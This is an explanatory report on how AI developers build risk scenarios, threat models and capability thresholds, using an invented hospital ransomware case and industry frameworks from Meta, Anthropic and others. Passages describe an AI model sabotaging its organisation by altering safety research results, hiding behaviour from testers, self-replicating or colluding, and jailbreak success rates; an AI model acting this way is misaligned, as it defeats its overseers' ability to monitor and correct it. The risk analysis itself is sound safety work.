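# Risk scenarios, threat models and risk models: how AI developers trace the path from capability to harm

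## What risk scenarios, threat models and risk models are

Risk modelling means working out how a technology could cause serious harm, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Engineers have done it for nuclear plants and aircraft for decades, but it is still new in artificial intelligence. The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, each publish a framework, which is a policy for finding, assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from their own models. These frameworks cover dangers such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control.

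For a model's abilities to lead to any of these harms, someone has to want the harm or the model itself has to go wrong. Several steps then have to succeed in sequence, and the defences along the way have to fail. Developers and researchers describe this chain with three tools. A risk scenario is one chain of events that leads from a source of danger to a specific harm. A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by which pathways and with which capabilities. A risk model is a structured set of scenarios with estimates, in numbers or words, of how likely and how severe each one is. People use these terms loosely, sometimes for the same document, so a reader can mistake a list of possible disasters for an estimate of their likelihood.

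### Hazard, harm and risk factor

A hazard is a source of possible harm, and harm is the damage that actually results, counted for instance in deaths or money. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, the nuclear risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick (1981) give the classic example of how hazard differs from risk. The ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small in a large liner. They write this as a rough equation, risk = hazard / safeguards, and conclude from it that more safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero. They also count awareness as a safeguard, because a driver who knows about a hole around the corner is safer than one who does not.

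With AI, the hazard is usually a dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, or a harmful tendency, such as a habit of deceiving the people who oversee the model. A risk factor is anything that makes a harm more likely or worse, including capabilities and many things outside the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists the number of malicious people, their resources, their willingness to use the model, and how well society has prepared. The developer's choices can also be risk factors, such as whether it releases the model to everyone or only to vetted customers.

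This is why a capability score is not a risk estimate. Suppose a model solves 70 per cent of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, a standard set of test problems. That figure doesn't measure deaths or financial losses over any period of time. To estimate those, an analyst has to specify who would use the model, against whom, past which defences and with what result. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) complain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that most public attempts to estimate AI risk stop at the score. In their terms, the score is an input parameter of a risk model, but developers have been presenting it as the output.

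A formula that Touzet and colleagues take from Wisakanto and colleagues makes the gap visible:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if the capability exists) × P(harm, if there is misuse)

Here P stands for probability. A capability test mainly helps estimate the first term. Two models could both certainly have the capability and still pose very different risks, because one is available to anyone who pays and the other only to the security teams of a few hospitals. Even the estimate of the first term is uncertain, since a benchmark usually measures a mixture of several abilities.

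The scores are still useful. Koessler and colleagues accept that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, but recommend that companies rely on it for most decisions because nobody can yet estimate risk reliably. They place capability between the computing power used to train a model, which is easiest to measure but furthest from harm, and risk, which is what people care about but is hardest to measure. This is a sensible argument for using capability tests, provided someone has traced how the capability could lead to harm.

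### Risk as a set of triplets

What would a full answer look like? According to Kaplan and Garrick, anyone who asks about a risk is asking three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The analyst lists the possible scenarios and answers the other two questions for each. The risk is the whole list:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

In this notation, sᵢ is a description of scenario number i, pᵢ is its probability, xᵢ is a measure of the damage it would do, and N is the number of scenarios. Each line of the list is a triplet. Kaplan and Garrick add a line for all the scenarios nobody has thought of. Students still learn the scheme from textbooks such as TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, but it has always had competitors. Aven (2010) lists several, including one that equates risk with the expected loss.

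Kaplan and Garrick define risk as probability and consequence, kept separate. They reject defining it as expected loss, which is probability times damage, added up over the scenarios. The distinction matters for catastrophes because two risks with the same expected loss can have very different worst cases. For example, suppose one factory has a yearly chance of 3 in 10 of an accident that kills one person, and nothing worse can happen there. A second has a 1 in 10 chance of one death, a 1 in 100 chance of ten deaths and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hundred. Both have an expected loss of 0.3 deaths a year, but a town deciding which to allow would want to know that only the second could kill a hundred people.

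They distinguish them by drawing a risk curve, which shows information that a single number cannot. The analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up the probabilities, starting from the worst. For the second factory, the chance of a hundred deaths or more is 0.001, of ten or more 0.011, and of one or more 0.111. Plotting these sums against the number of deaths gives the curve. The sums are valid only if the scenarios do not overlap, so that no accident is counted twice.

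A single curve is not enough either, because it does not show how sure the analyst is of it. Kaplan and Garrick therefore distinguish frequency, which is how often something happens over many trials, from probability, which is a degree of belief. An analyst who does not know how often a turbine fails can still assign probabilities to the possible frequencies, and the single curve then becomes a family of curves. Readers can see from these curves, for example, that the analyst is 90 per cent confident that accidents with ten or more deaths occur no more than once in fifty years.

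People often object that they cannot use probabilities because they have no data. Kaplan and Garrick reply that probability is meant for exactly that situation. This is the most useful part of their paper for AI, where history offers very few cases. Touzet and colleagues mostly agree, and favour numbers because numbers can be compared and later checked against incidents. But they also warn about quantitative bias, the tendency to trust a figure because it looks precise. Both points seem right. A number drawn from thin evidence is still worth having if it comes with an honest range, but people who quote it tend to drop the range.

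In a footnote to their 1981 paper, Kaplan and Garrick define a hazard as the set of triplets that makes up a risk with the probabilities removed, leaving only scenarios and consequences, (sᵢ, xᵢ). When Koessler and colleagues looked at AI developers' practice in June 2024, they found that companies seemed mostly to consider whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm and to pay little attention to how likely it was, so by Kaplan and Garrick's definition the companies were describing hazards.

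### One hospital attack, told three ways

The difference between the three tools is easiest to see in a single case. In this invented example, a criminal group uses an AI model to attack a hospital with ransomware, which is software that scrambles a victim's files so that the criminals can demand money for the key.

In this **risk scenario**, four criminals have access to a general-purpose AI model that writes fluent email in any language and navigates unfamiliar networks well. The developer has trained the model to refuse criminal requests, but the group breaks the job into pieces that look harmless. It picks a regional hospital whose billing office shares a network with its wards. The model drafts an email that appears to come from the hospital's payroll provider. The mail filter lets it through, and a clerk types a password into a false login page. With that password and more help from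 the model, the group reaches the computers that hold patient records and laboratory results, and the hospital's monitoring software raises no alarm. The group deletes the backups and scrambles the files, so doctors go back to paper. The emergency department turns ambulances away, every hospital nearby is full, and a stroke patient gets treatment an hour too late and dies.

Touzet and colleagues give a checklist for a well-formed scenario, and the story meets it. It includes the hazard (the model's skill at deception and intrusion) and a precondition (the shared network). The events come in causal order and end in a concrete harm. The story also includes the barriers that could have prevented that harm: the model's refusals, the mail filter, the monitoring, the backups and the spare beds elsewhere.

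The hospital story is so specific that it has practically no chance of happening exactly as described, with a payroll email and a stroke patient. Kaplan and Garrick faced the same problem with reactors, and argued that a scenario such as "pipe break" stands for a category of breaks of different kinds and sizes. The hospital story likewise has to stand for all attacks in which criminals trick an employee, disable one hospital's clinical systems and cause deaths.

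A **threat model** of the same case describes the general kinds of attacker, target and method rather than one sequence of events. The potential attackers are small groups that want money, have modest technical skill and would rather attack an easy target than a famous one. Hospitals suit them because a hospital can hardly function without its computers and is under pressure to pay quickly. Such groups have at least three ways in, since they can trick an employee, buy a stolen password from other criminals, or exploit software that the hospital has not updated. The AI capabilities that matter are persuasive writing, finding flaws in software and moving through a network without help. The group already has patience and a way to launder the ransom, but it lacks a skilled intruder, and an AI model might fill that role.

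The threat model is more useful to a developer than the story because it identifies which capabilities to test and which users to worry about. It leaves out the stroke patient and the order of events. Like the story, it also leaves out likelihood. It gives reasons to think that the attack is possible and attractive, but doesn't indicate whether to expect one such attack in a decade or fifty in a year.

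**As a risk model.** The analyst lists several scenarios that do not overlap and estimates the likelihood and severity of each. The estimates can be words instead of numbers. Those in the table are made-up examples.

| Scenario | Likelihood per attempt | Harm | What the AI model might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group gets a password, and the hospital notices and locks the account | Fairly likely | A few days of staff time | Many more attempts, because good emails become cheap |
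| The group scrambles the office computers, and the wards keep working | Unlikely | Lost income, leaked records | More groups able to get this far |
| The group disables the clinical systems of one hospital and destroys its backups | Very unlikely | Cancelled operations, heavy costs, possibly deaths | Replaces the skilled intruder the group lacks |
| The group breaks into a supplier and disables many hospitals at once | Extremely unlikely | Deaths across a region | Unclear; depends on how well the model finds new software flaws |

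The first three columns express Kaplan and Garrick's triplets in words. Comparing the rows shows that the effect of cheaper emails, which is probably the easiest to demonstrate in a test, applies mainly to the least harmful scenario.

One analyst may use "very unlikely" to mean one in fifty and another to mean one in ten thousand, and readers of the table can't see that they disagree. Some organisations compromise by tying each word to a range of numbers. Touzet and colleagues point to the British government's National Risk Register, which places dangers from pandemics to cyberattacks on a single grid of likelihood against impact. Estimates can also be fully numerical, and researchers at SaferAI, where most of the paper's authors work, have produced such estimates for nine cyberattack scenarios.

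Whether analysts estimate risk in words or numbers, they can underestimate it by treating the steps as independent. In a real hospital, the same small budget pays for the mail filter, the monitoring and the backups. If the filter is poor, the monitoring probably is too, so the chance that all three fail together is much higher than the product of their separate failure probabilities. Repeated attacks are also dependent, because attackers learn. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a group whose first hundred phishing attempts fail and which uses what it learned from them in attempt 101. An analyst who assumes that every attempt has the same, independent chance of success will underestimate the chance that one eventually works.

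### Event trees and fault trees

Safety engineers have two standard methods for finding the scenarios on such a list. An event tree starts from a cause and works forward to the possible outcomes, while a fault tree starts from a harm and works backward to its causes. The Reactor Safety Study, a large American assessment of nuclear accidents published in 1975, used both, and much of Kaplan and Garrick's discussion responds to the arguments it caused.

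For the hospital, an event tree might begin when the clerk types the password into the false page. The analyst then goes through the defences in the order the attackers meet them and splits the tree at each one.

1. Does the monitoring catch the strange login? If it does, the hospital resets a password and the matter is over.
2. If not, do the wards have a network of their own? If they do, billing stops and patients notice nothing.
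3. If not, does the hospital have backups that the group cannot reach? If it does, the disruption lasts a few days.
4. If not, can nearby hospitals take the emergency patients? If they can, the result is cancelled operations and a very large bill. If they cannot, people may die.

Four questions give five endings, and each ending is a scenario for the risk model. The method is good at finding outcomes that nobody set out to look for. For instance, "cyberattack on a hospital" doesn't bring to mind a billing failure that leaves patients unharmed, yet this may be much more common than deaths. To estimate risk from the tree, the analyst needs a probability at each split, *given* that everything before it has already gone wrong.

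The fault tree for the same case begins at the other end, with the deaths. The analyst asks what must have been true for patients to die this way, and joins the answers with AND, where all of them are necessary, and OR, where any one will do:

Deaths = (tricked employee OR stolen password OR outdated software) AND monitoring misses the intruder AND wards share the network AND backups are within reach AND no nearby hospital has room

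The analyst can use this to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the harm. There are three here, each consisting of one way in plus the same four failures of defence.

In this tree, the model's skill at writing emails strengthens only one of three alternatives joined by OR. If criminals can already buy hospital passwords for a small sum, a better email adds little to the total risk, even if the model does very well in a test of persuasion. A model that can evade the monitoring matters more, because the monitoring has to fail in all three cut sets. Similarly, training staff to spot false emails closes one way in, while backups that the attackers cannot reach block every combination in the tree.

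Touzet and colleagues describe the usual way to combine the two methods, in which an event tree lays out the sequence and a separate fault tree explains each failure within it. A small fault tree for "the group can reach the backups" could include two possible causes, that the backups share an administrator's password with everything else or that nobody ever disconnected them from the network. A bow-tie diagram puts a fault tree on one side of a central event, such as the group taking over the clinical systems, and an event tree on the other.

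But both kinds of tree consist of things that fail, so they can overlook accidents that happen while every part works as its designers intended. Touzet and colleagues recommend adding a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which treats a system as controllers that give instructions and receive feedback, and identifies instructions that are unsafe in context. In their example, an automated filter approves a disguised request for a dangerous laboratory protocol while the human who could overrule it is slow to respond. An analyst who checked the components one at a time for a broken part could easily miss this problem.

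### Rival meanings of the terms

People have long complained about confusing terminology in the risk sciences. The record of UCLA's *The Starr/Garrick Special Symposium on Quantitative Risk Assessment* (2001) mentions "linguistic chaos", as specialists had not even agreed on what "probability" and "uncertainty" meant. AI developers then added vocabulary from a second field.

"Threat model" comes from computer security, where it covers working out who might attack a system, what they want and how they could get it, and then deciding which defences to build first. In a footnote, Koessler and colleagues cite Adam Shostack's 2014 book on the subject for the ranking of defences. Security engineers also adapted the fault tree into the attack tree, which replaces the harm at the top with the attacker's goal and uses the branches below to show the ways to reach it. The term "threat model" still implies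 an attacker, and Koessler and colleagues worry that it may narrow developers' attention to security risks.

Current authors disagree about what "risk model" and "threat model" cover, and about which includes the other. Under the strictest definition, from Touzet and colleagues, a risk model must include both scenarios, because estimates alone leave out much of what could go wrong, and estimates, because decision-makers need them to weigh one danger against another. Touzet and colleagues treat threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling in which an adversary usually intends the harm, although they note that the American standards agency NIST also counts threats with no adversary. Koessler and colleagues call any mapping of the pathways from risk factors to harm a risk model, and treat "threat model" as the more common name for the same thing. On the forum LessWrong, where much of the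 early discussion of AI catastrophe took place, a risk model is instead part of a threat model. LessWrong's *Threat Models (AI)* defines a threat model as a story of how a risk plays out, and quotes the researcher Rohin Shah, for whom the ideal threat model combines an account of how people come to build artificial general intelligence with a "risk model" of how that leads to existential catastrophe.

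The first threat model in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, is sabotage by the AI model itself, with no human attacker involved. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the model Claude Mythos Preview, also has a "Threat model" chapter, which lists specific pathways. A LessWrong post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic …*, quotes the wording from the company's August report. In that wording, an AI model with powerful access inside an organisation uses that access, on its own initiative, to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, which raises the risk of serious harm later. The example given is altering the results of safety research.

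The term "threat model" arguably still fits when the adversary is a misaligned model, one with goals or tendencies that its developer did not intend. An adversary reacts to defences, so a record without incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a hazard like a burst pipe. A misaligned model might react in the same way if it could hide what it was doing from the people testing it. An analyst who considered only human adversaries would not ask whether current models can do that. It is an empirical question, and Anthropic's case for low risk depends heavily on the answer being no.

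From here on, this report uses "threat model" as broadly as Anthropic does, so the source of the harm may be a criminal, a state or the AI model itself. A "pathway" is a route from hazard to harm, described more generally than a scenario. For example, "criminals trick an employee and disable the hospital" is a pathway, and the scenario with the payroll email and the stroke patient is one specific version of it. "Risk model" has the strict meaning that Touzet and colleagues give it, so a list of pathways with no estimate of likelihood or severity is not a risk model, even if its publisher calls it one. The estimates may be in words.

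## How industry frameworks turn a threat model into a capability threshold

After training a model, a developer has to decide whether to release it and with what protections. A threat model doesn't settle this, because most of the attackers and methods it describes will exist whatever the developer does. Developers therefore identify the abilities that would make an attack much easier and set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they have to test further or add safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' policies by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists these thresholds first among the elements the policies share.

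### From expert advice to a list of capabilities

*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the usual method. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Developers first consult specialists about which severe harms deserve a closer look. Analysts can then start with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how AI might help to cause it, as in a fault tree. They can also start with what models can do and project how someone might misuse it, as in an event tree. The Forum thinks effective threat modelling usually combines the two approaches.

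Developers next narrow the subject until they can test it. To do this they use forecasts, surveys, workshops, the history of similar technologies and tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis. "Biological and chemical weapons" is far too broad. "Helping people of low or moderate skill to develop known chemical weapons" specifies an actor and a task, and it requires different tests from "helping highly skilled people to develop new biological weapons". This work produces detailed scenarios that list the tasks an adversary must complete, the model capabilities that would help and the other tools the adversary would need.

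In the hospital example, the broad context is a cyberattack that stops medical care. If experts confirm that most criminal groups are mainly held back by the lack of a skilled intruder, the analyst would narrow the scenario to groups of modest skill and test whether the model can move through a defended network without help, leaving out its skill at writing emails. If the experts are wrong about what criminals find hard, the developer will test the wrong capability.

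### Two thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two thresholds that developers apply in sequence. An *enabling capability threshold* marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer released the model without extra safeguards. Google's "Critical Capability Levels" are an example. A model that crosses one may never cause harm, but its developer must then assess the risk more rigorously.

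An *acceptable training or deployment threshold* applies to the model together with its safeguards, and determines whether the developer may release the model or continue training it. Developers combine the test results with how well they expect the safeguards to work and how well society could withstand an attack, which takes much more judgement. OpenAI, for example, checks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and people can reasonably disagree about what is sufficient.

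The arrangement is an if-then promise that the developer will take certain measures if a model has a certain capability. It lets a company prepare for dangers that do not exist yet without putting every safeguard in place in advance.

### Three places to start

Most developers start from capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) collects its members' cyber thresholds as they stood in January. A model crosses Amazon's threshold if it materially helps a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, find valuable new software flaws and automate their use. The help has to go beyond what public research and tools already offer. So a capability threshold often contains a scenario with an actor, a task and a baseline, though Amazon's doesn't specify the victim or the damage.

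Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts with a list of catastrophic outcomes, links threat scenarios to each, and then identifies the capabilities that would enable those scenarios. Meta argues that the outcomes it wants to prevent will change less than its models' capabilities.

Meta's earlier framework based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. The current version, which Meta announced in April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), bases them mainly on whether the model could "substantially contribute" to one. The new rule is stricter. For example, a model that does a skilled intruder's work for a few dollars contributes substantially to a criminal group's attack on the hospital, even if it doesn't uniquely enable the attack because the group could hire a person instead.

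Under the current rules, Meta rates a model "high" if deploying it could substantially contribute to any of the scenarios, and "moderate or lower" if not. It rates a model "critical" if merely continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a scenario, or if deploying it could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned setting. Meta now uses the old phrase "uniquely enable" only in this last condition.

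The outcomes have also been less stable than Meta's argument implies. In January, Meta's first cyber outcome was the automated takeover of a corporate network with best-practice protection, such as having every update installed, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Meta now considers targets with security typical of their kind. This description can include a hospital with outdated software, which the old one excluded, so a less capable model can now meet the threshold.

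For loss of control, where people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down, Meta uses two outcomes, losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment and losing the ability to monitor its behaviour afterwards. It uses these rather than a list of catastrophes because many catastrophes may be impossible to foresee. Many pathways to disaster include one of these failures, much as every cut set in the hospital's fault tree included a monitoring failure.

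Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, considers the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability together in the framework it published with Concordia AI in 2025. The areas it covers include self-replication and collusion between AI systems, so the threat source can be the AI itself. One advantage of this approach is that it accounts for the deployment environment from the start. A model that knows how to move through a hospital network is less dangerous as a chatbot with no tools than as an agent that can run commands on the billing office's computers. A developer who starts from capabilities has to account for this difference later, when judging whether the deployment is acceptable.

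### From outcome to test: Meta's Cyber 1

Meta's first cyber outcome, Cyber 1, is that AI makes it substantially easier or cheaper to carry out a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Meta gives one threat scenario for this outcome, in which an AI system contributes substantially to breaking into an organisation with typical security, perhaps to demand a ransom or steal its most valuable designs. The break-in takes much less money or time than attackers would need without frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models).

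Meta then gives examples of capabilities that would make this possible. They include running an intrusion from start to finish in a well-defended network without setting off alarms, writing personalised phishing emails in huge numbers, creating malware that evades common detection tools, and mapping a complex network much faster than a professional could.

Testing starts with simple "capture the flag" challenges, hacking puzzles in which the solver exploits a flaw to find a hidden piece of text. Each has a single target and minimal defences. Meta scores models by pass@10, the probability that a model solves a puzzle at least once in ten independent attempts. If a model scores below 75 per cent in every category of puzzle, Meta rates it "moderate or lower" and requires no harder tests. If it reaches 75 per cent in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and will not deploy it before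 completing the harder tests.

The bar is lower than it sounds. If a model solves a puzzle with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

and if every puzzle is equally hard, a score of 75 per cent requires a p of only about 13 per cent. A low bar makes sense for a screening test. Real attackers can also try again, and the cost of a false alarm is some extra testing.

The harder tests resemble the scenario more closely. In Meta's example of a result that would confirm a "high" rating, the model takes over a realistic corporate-scale network of many machines from start to finish, at least once in ten attempts, without triggering an alert from standard defences.

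Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) illustrates this procedure. With its safeguards removed, the model scored 97.0 per cent at pass@10 on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level puzzles, so Meta gave it the harder tests. The tests for Cyber 1 were ten simulated attacks across several connected machines, with 20 attempts at each. The model completed one of the ten attacks, in one of its 20 attempts. It gained a foothold in six and got further into the network in four of those. The previous version had gained a foothold in three and never got further.

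That result is about as close to the threshold as it could be. If Meta had made only ten of the 20 attempts, it would have had an even chance of missing the single success. Taking its other cyber tests into account, Meta concluded that it could not rule out a "high" rating and adopted it as a precaution, although in one passage of the same report it states more firmly that the model had demonstrated capabilities at that level. Other companies' models were already much better at these attacks. Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded in 0.5 per cent of single attempts, compared with 16.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 26.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Meta has since released stronger models, which it introduced in October in *Muse Wonder* (2026).

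Meta rated Muse Spark 1.1 "moderate or lower" with its safeguards in place and released it. The published evidence for this rating consists largely of the model's refusals. In a test of requests for help with catastrophic cyber misuse, 3.9 per cent of attempts to get round the model's training succeeded, against 18.1 per cent for GPT-5.5. This is a good score, but it can't be converted into the probability of an attack. A determined group can rephrase its request and try again, though Meta's measures against persistent misuse might stop it. Meta withholds the details of these measures to avoid weakening them. Its "high" and "moderate" ratings describe how much a model could contribute to an attack, not how often to expect one, so they are not risk estimates in Kaplan and Garrick's sense.

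### How much of a scenario each test covers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three common kinds of assessment, which differ in how much of a threat scenario they cover.

In a **relative capability assessment**, the developer compares the new model with an older one it has already judged safe, without testing the scenario itself. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, for instance, the developer can apply the earlier judgement to it. This takes only days and is often enough for models well behind the frontier. It becomes unreliable near a threshold, where a small gain on a benchmark may be a large step towards a dangerous ability. It can also miss new skills, such as operating a computer, that the older benchmarks didn't measure.

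In a **bottleneck assessment**, the developer tests whether the model helps people past one step that experts believe stops most attackers. For example, if experts think that novices trying to make a biological weapon usually fail at the laboratory work, the developer tests whether the model can get novices through laboratory procedures. If novices with the model still perform far below specialists, the developer treats the bottleneck as intact and the risk as low.

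This reasoning works only if the step is necessary, which in a fault tree means it is joined to the other steps by AND. If attackers have another way around the step, it is one branch of an OR, and a model can fail the test and still help them. The Frontier Model Forum raises a similar problem, that experts may specify the wrong bottleneck. It also warns that developers usually test one model at a time, whereas an attacker could get ideas from one model and use another to carry them out.

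A **threat simulation assessment** tests a large part of the scenario from end to end. Researchers might ask novices to carry out a safe imitation of the main steps in making a weapon, giving the model to half of them and ordinary online resources to the rest. The difference between the groups' success rates is the uplift. Researchers don't have to guess which step is the bottleneck. But the results can overstate the danger, because the organisers provide a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find. A small trial can also miss a real effect because of statistical noise.

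Simulations take so many resources that the Forum suggests running some of them only occasionally, to assess AI models in general. It presents the three kinds of assessment as a rough sequence, in which the developer moves to a more demanding one whenever a less demanding one can't show that the model is safe, though in practice companies may run them in parallel. Meta's cyber procedure combines them, using puzzles to screen models with little effort and attacks across several machines to simulate much of the scenario. Its harder tests also include automating any single step that Meta's threat modelling has identified as a current bottleneck.

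For cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report tells developers to find those steps by writing each scenario as a kill chain, the sequence of stages an attacker has to complete. Security specialists already have standard versions, such as Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, and a large catalogue of known attack techniques called MITRE ATT&CK. The developer records what skills, tools and resources it assumes the attacker has, then marks the stages where attackers tend to get stuck and AI could help them most. The developer can then concentrate tests and safeguards on those stages.

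The Forum admits to some large gaps. Most thresholds concern people with little skill, and the frameworks generally don't cover how the best-resourced hacking groups would use AI, although these groups may be able to do the most harm. Companies also haven't agreed on how much uplift counts as "significant", or decided how to treat a model that gives many novices a little help each, which might overwhelm defenders even if no single attack is remarkable.

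### Working back from a level of risk

None of this explains why the line should be at 75 per cent of the puzzles, or at one network in ten attempts. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies base most decisions on capabilities, but they think the thresholds need better justification. They propose that a developer first decide how much risk is acceptable, for example by setting a maximum yearly probability of an event that kills more than a certain number of people. The developer would then use this risk threshold to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous without safeguards.

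Some invented numbers show how this would work. Suppose society will tolerate at most one extra fatal hospital attack per century because of an AI model, or 0.01 a year. Each year 50 criminal groups attempt such an attack, and once a group is through the network, the remaining steps lead to deaths one time in 1,000. The most that the model may add to each group's chance of getting through the network is

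0.01 / (50 × 1/1,000) = 0.2

or 20 percentage points. A developer could look for an effect of this size by giving the model to half of the volunteers in a trial. The capability threshold now has a reason behind it, and anyone who dislikes it can say which of the numbers they would change.

The objection is that nobody knows these numbers. If there are 500 groups instead of 50, the limit drops to 2 percentage points, which is too small for most trials to detect. If there are only 5, no model could exceed the limit, even one that got every group through every network. A tenfold error in either direction makes the threshold useless, and errors that large are quite likely for rare catastrophes. The Frontier Model Forum also considers risk thresholds hard to apply reliably. Its 2025 report notes that nuclear engineers can often use records of component failure rates, while most numerical estimates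 for AI come from asking experts.

Still, a developer that sets its threshold at "PhD-level biology" has also made unwritten assumptions about how many people would misuse such a model and how far they would get. Koessler and colleagues ask only that risk estimates inform the thresholds. Even poor estimates can do that, because they show which assumption matters most. In this example, it would be worth finding out how many criminal groups attack hospitals before spending more on the trial. But the estimates can't yet justify a precise threshold.

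### A fixed baseline or marginal risk

The calculation counted only the risk that one model adds. Developers disagree about what to compare that risk with, and the Frontier Model Forum describes two approaches. A developer can use a fixed baseline, such as the world of 2023, or it can consider marginal risk, which is the risk its model adds beyond what existing tools and other companies' models already make possible.

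It makes sense to judge a model by its marginal risk, because withholding it protects few hospitals if criminals can already download an equally capable one for free. The main objection is what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose that ten models are released in turn, and each makes a successful attack 10 per cent more likely than it was before. Every developer can truthfully say that its model added little, but by the end a successful attack is about 2.6 times as likely as at the start. A single reckless release can also raise the baseline against which all developers measure their models.

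A fixed baseline would reveal that growth. But it would put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors kept weaker safeguards, and the Forum doubts that developers could keep to one without common standards. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

As of June 2025, Microsoft and Amazon measured uplift against tools already available. OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a similar model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI announced the change, confirmed that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully and stayed more protective than the competitor. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to assess a model before safeguards were applied, but it too could reconsider the safeguards it required if a rival went ahead without them.

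Meta has since moved towards a fixed baseline. In 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, it focused on outcomes that nobody could achieve with existing tools, including other frontier models. Under that rule, a competitor's new model could shrink the list of outcomes that counted. The current version of Meta's framework instead compares each outcome with what people could do without general-purpose AI, so competitors' releases no longer affect the baseline and Meta can't cite them to justify a dangerous model.

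In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to keep risk below an absolute level regardless of what other companies do. It argued that if one developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful companies determine how fast AI advances, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

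This argument concerns what companies should promise, and it doesn't justify measuring risk only at the margin. A company can report the total risk from its models, say what level would be acceptable and admit that it won't stay below that level unilaterally. Readers could then at least see the total grow. But if every developer reasons as Anthropic does, none of them stops. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies commit to safety standards at least as strict as those in use across the industry and share enough information for others to do the same. That might prevent a race to weaken safeguards, but the combined risk from ten equally careful developers could still exceed what any of them would have accepted at the start.

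## Google DeepMind's attack chains: choosing scenarios from recorded cyberattacks

A capability threshold is only as good as the scenarios behind it, and a developer can imagine far more scenarios than it can test. One way to choose among them is to start with attacks people have already attempted. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) did this at Google DeepMind in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. Google was well placed to do this because hackers use its AI model, Gemini, and its security staff track hackers' activity.

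### Seven chains from 12,000 attempts

For the main record, Google's Threat Intelligence Group collected more than 12,000 real instances of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks, involving hackers from more than 20 countries. An instance is a use of AI, not a completed attack. Examples include looking up publicly reported software flaws, making a fraudulent email more persuasive and inventing a company profile. The record therefore shows which parts of an attack hackers want help with, but not how many attacks succeeded because of AI.

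To learn which attacks do serious damage, Rodriguez and colleagues added a database of significant cyber events from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and detailed break-in reconstructions from Mandiant, Google's security firm. They then selected types of attack that are common, can do severe harm and would probably become easier with AI. To judge whether AI would make an attack easier, they looked for stages that had always depended on human ingenuity, time or specialist skill.

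They ended up with seven representative attack chains:

- phishing, which tricks people into giving attackers access
- malware, which includes ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a website or network until it stops working
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communication between two parties
- SQL injection, which exploits the way a website talks to its database
- zero-day attacks, which use a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about
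- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page

These chains are pathways rather than scenarios, since "phishing" specifies a technique but no attacker or harm. They also overlap. The invented hospital attack, which began with a false payroll email and ended with scrambled files, belongs to both phishing and malware, and Rodriguez and colleagues list a ransomware attack on the lender LoanDepot as an example of phishing. The overlap doesn't matter when deciding what to test, but an analyst who added up probabilities across the seven chains would count some attacks twice.

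The selection is also hard for outsiders to check, because Rodriguez and colleagues describe their criteria in words and don't score the types of attack they left out. For instance, attacks through a software supplier have no chain of their own, although the SolarWinds attack of 2020 spread that way and was among the most expensive they studied.

### Which stages cost attackers most

Rodriguez and colleagues think the main danger is that AI will make attacks much cheaper. Finding an unknown software flaw can take an expert months, so only well-resourced groups have been able to carry out the most sophisticated attacks. If AI does much of that work, more groups can afford these attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues propose to track the price of a basket of attacks as AI improves, and they compare this to how statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods.

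They divide each attack into the seven stages of Lockheed Martin's kill chain, which the table below lists. They first drew up a list of likely bottlenecks from Mandiant's data, and then checked it with a survey:

1. They picked 13 very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including the Stuxnet attack, the WannaCry outbreak and the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service.
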